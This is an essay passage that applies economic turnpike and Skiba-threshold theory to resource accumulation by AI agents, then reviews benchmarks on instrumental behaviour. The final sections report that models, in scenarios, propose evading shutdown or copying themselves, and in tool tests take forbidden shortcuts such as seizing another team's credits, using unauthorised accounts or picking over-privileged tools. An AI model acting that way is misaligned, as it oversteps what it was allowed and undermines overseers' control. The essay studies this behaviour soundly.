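Suppose a stock grows by a factor of 1.1 in any period that starts with fewer than 10 units, and by 1.5 otherwise. At β = 0.9, only the faster growth makes up for discounting. With ten periods to go, an agent that starts with at least 4.24 units should wait, because it will reach 10 in time to benefit from the faster growth. An agent that starts with less should spend at once. This difference does not depend on the agents' goals. With twenty periods to go, the threshold falls to 1.64 units.

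Economists call a dividing line of this kind a *Skiba threshold*, after A. K. Skiba, who in 1978 studied economies in which returns first increase and then diminish. *A Nonsmooth, Nonconvex Model of Optimal Growth* (Kamihigashi and Roy, 2003) allows increasing returns at any scale and sudden jumps in output. In its one-good economy, the best path never reverses direction. The same economy can shrink to nothing if it starts with a small stock and grow without limit if it starts with a large one.

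They also show that a turnpike theorem still holds for patient agents. In most cases, as β approaches 1, the best path from a given starting stock ends up near the golden rule, which they define as the smallest stock that gives the highest sustainable consumption. If sustainable consumption has no maximum, the path either grows forever or settles at a very large stock. Increasing returns therefore matter most for agents that are impatient or have little time. An AI agent that controls one rented server might have no reason to accumulate, even if an agent with the same goal and a thousand servers would have one.

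### Technology that changes or runs down

In Radner's model, technology is fixed, so the planner's best proportions are the same at every date. Later theorems rely on much weaker assumptions. McKenzie (1976) allowed technology to change over time, and Gantz (1980), in *A Strong Turnpike Theorem for a Nonstationary von Neumann-Gale Production Model*, treated the same problem for a von Neumann-type economy.

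In those models technology changes by itself, but in Panek's model, published in Economics and Business Review, it improves only through investment. In each period the planner can divert some output to investment, which adds to the production processes available in the next period. Technology can improve only up to a limit, and the turnpike is the bundle of fastest rays under that limiting technology. Once the best plan reaches this bundle, it stays there, except perhaps in the last period.

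An AI system that does research would improve its technology in much the same way, but Panek's planner knows in advance what every investment will achieve. Two AI agents that want the same final goods might disagree about whether batteries or reactors will improve faster, and so build different things from the first day. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes that all planners have the same correct forecast.

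Von Neumann's economy can also make more of every input, whereas a real one can run out of ore or fossil fuel. A mix of goods that includes a fixed share of such an input can't last. Suppose that growing by a factor of 1.5 uses up one unit of nonrenewable fuel for each unit of stock, and that an agent starts with one unit of stock and 100 of fuel. If its final project needs no fuel, the agent grows its stock until the fuel runs out in the tenth period. If the project burns one unit of fuel for each unit of stock, the agent must save some fuel, so it grows only part of its stock in the ninth period and then spends its stock and remaining fuel on the project.

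The two agents act identically for eight periods because fuel is plentiful at first and growth uses most of it only near the end. If they had started with 5 units of fuel, their actions would have diverged in the third period. An agent that wants to leave the fuel in the ground would act differently from both of them from the start.

Random shocks are less of a problem for turnpikes than a wrong forecast, since economists and control theorists have proved turnpike theorems for systems with shocks. But shocks can have large effects near a Skiba threshold. Kamihigashi and Roy point out that the long-run outcome in an economy with such a threshold depends largely on the starting stock if there are no shocks, but largely on the shocks if there are.

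### Rivals

A single planner controls everything in Radner's economy, so moving away from the ray can only lower the planner's own score. With several agents, each agent's best plan depends on what the others do.

Suppose two agents share the stock in the grow-or-spend model. Either can spend all of it at any date, and if both try at the same time, each gets half. If both wait until the last date, each gets half of the final stock, but an agent that acts one period earlier gets all of a smaller stock worth 74 percent as much. Its rival reasons the same way and would act a period before that. Both therefore spend immediately, although waiting ten periods would have been worth 20 times as much. They do this whatever their projects are, so they still converge, but on grabbing the stock instead of growing it. They could both wait only if βg were above 2, because half of the later stock would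 then be worth more than all of the earlier one.

Agents that own their stocks have less reason to hurry. In *Turnpike Properties of Capital Accumulation Games*, Chaim Fershtman and Eitan Muller (1986) studied firms whose profits depend on their rivals' capital as well as their own. They showed that a turnpike can still arise in equilibrium, where each firm's investment plan is its best response to the others' plans. Over a long horizon, the firms' capital stays near a steady state most of the time, even if they start with different amounts.

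When two firms compete, each firm's turnpike depends on its rival's running objective. Suppose the yearly profit on a machine is 12 minus the total number of machines in the market. A firm alone would settle at 6 machines, and two rivals would settle at 4 each. If one firm's machines cost 3 more a year to run, that firm would settle at 2 and its rival at 5. The rival has one more machine than before, although its own goals and technology have not changed.

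This calculation assumes that neither firm tries to influence the other. If firms can observe and respond to each other's stocks of machines, one may build more early to discourage its rival, and a head start could then have lasting effects. AI agents will usually have rivals, including the people and companies that already own most resources.

### Agents that plan badly

All these theorems describe optimal or nearly optimal plans. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) argues that language models that reason step by step tend to choose whatever looks best at each step. This works over short horizons, but over long ones it leads to early mistakes that are hard to undo.

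Suppose such an agent wants machines and starts the machine and fuel economy with 80 machines and 20 units of fuel. It turns all its output into machines in the first period, which leaves it with 88 machines and no fuel, so it cannot produce anything more. The best ten-period plan yields 207 machines. A similar agent that wants fuel would make only fuel. Their goals would be obvious after one period, so short-sighted planning removes both the convergence and the difficulty of telling the agents apart.

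*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) comes close to setting AI agents a problem with only a terminal target. Language models run a simulated software company for 500 days. Each agent starts with 1 million dollars and no customers, and only its final cash counts. It sets prices, advertises, funds research and negotiates with large customers, but it can't directly observe how satisfied they are.

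Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished above $1 million in their best runs, and a simple program with fixed rules did better than every model. The models had the same target but followed different strategies. Claude Fable 5 kept adjusting its strategy until late in the run. Claude Opus 4.8 explored widely at first and became passive once it had built up some cash, while Claude Opus 4.7 soon turned to cutting costs. The agents therefore did not converge on the same means even when they shared a goal. With only three runs per model, some of these differences may be due to chance.

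Other simulations have had similar results. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in a simulated startup for a year and found that the best predictor of success was whether a model kept notes. Failure to spot dishonest clients accounted for 47 percent of bankruptcies. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), only 16 percent of language-model runs lasted the full horizon. The human experts always lasted the full horizon and finished with nearly twice the best model's score.

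These failures may not last. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* reports that a small model, LLaMA-8B, using a planning method called FLARE, often outperformed GPT-4o using ordinary step-by-step reasoning. As models plan better, they should more closely resemble the planners in the theorems. An agent that replans often can also stay near a turnpike with a fairly short planning horizon, as the fishery example showed.

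Consistent discounting is a separate requirement. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between smaller sums of money soon and larger sums later, and most models' choices did not fit consistent discounting. This suggests that these models have no fixed discount factor β, in which case the theorems that depend on one don't apply to them directly. Even a fixed β would not be enough if it were very low, since almost any path can then be optimal.

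### Do AI agents take more than they need?

In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues published InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that tests directly for instrumental behaviour. It has 76 written scenarios in which a model might propose to evade shutdown, copy itself or gain extra privileges. A second model judges the answers.

The results depend heavily on the prompt. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) added a short instruction to every scenario. When the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 Instruct model was instructed to put completing its objective first and preserve its ability to act, the judge found instrumental behaviour in 81.69 percent of its answers. When the model was instructed to be transparent and accept being overruled, the figure was 2.82 percent. These figures describe what the model writes under each instruction and don't show what it would do by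 default or with real tools.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models with working tools on seven office-like tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that policy usually forbade. In one task, the agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall and could take credits from another team. In another, it could get a larger computing quota by submitting a job from an account it had no permission to use.

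The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Blocking the official procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. Telling the models the task was critical made no difference. When policy permitted the shortcut, making it useless lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points, which suggests that the models took shortcuts partly because they were useful.

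The agents that took these shortcuts showed little sign of open-ended accumulation. In one budget run, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took exactly 500 from the other team. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Most agents that took a shortcut had tried the official procedure first. However, the tasks were short and offered no stock that an agent could build up for later use. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that their results don't by themselves confirm the instrumental convergence thesis.

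Other experiments test whether agents take more *authority* than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. For example, an agent asked to change an employee's manager could use the normal personnel system or write directly to the company database. Any of the six tools could do the job, but each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error the first time an agent tried it. Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in more than 30 percent of scenarios.

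*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with eight models. It also counted agents that turned to a powerful tool only after every ordinary one had failed once, although a second attempt would have worked. The table gives the results for five of the models. For the last column, the agents were told to use the least authority necessary, and each tool had a label showing how powerful it was.

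| Model | Used a powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Used a powerful tool at any point | At any point, with instruction and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 39.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 3.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had low figures, but without the instruction and labels it also finished only 20 percent of the tasks. When it didn't finish, it had usually stopped and reported the errors instead of trying again.

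Parkinson and colleagues also ran the scenarios without errors on three small models. The two Qwen3 models used a powerful tool in only 8.1 and 6.1 percent of these cases, so most of their use of powerful tools was a reaction to failure. By contrast, a planner on a turnpike builds up its stocks even when nothing has gone wrong. The agents also had at most five turns and no later task that extra authority would have helped with, so the instrumental convergence thesis gives no strong reason to expect them to seek it.
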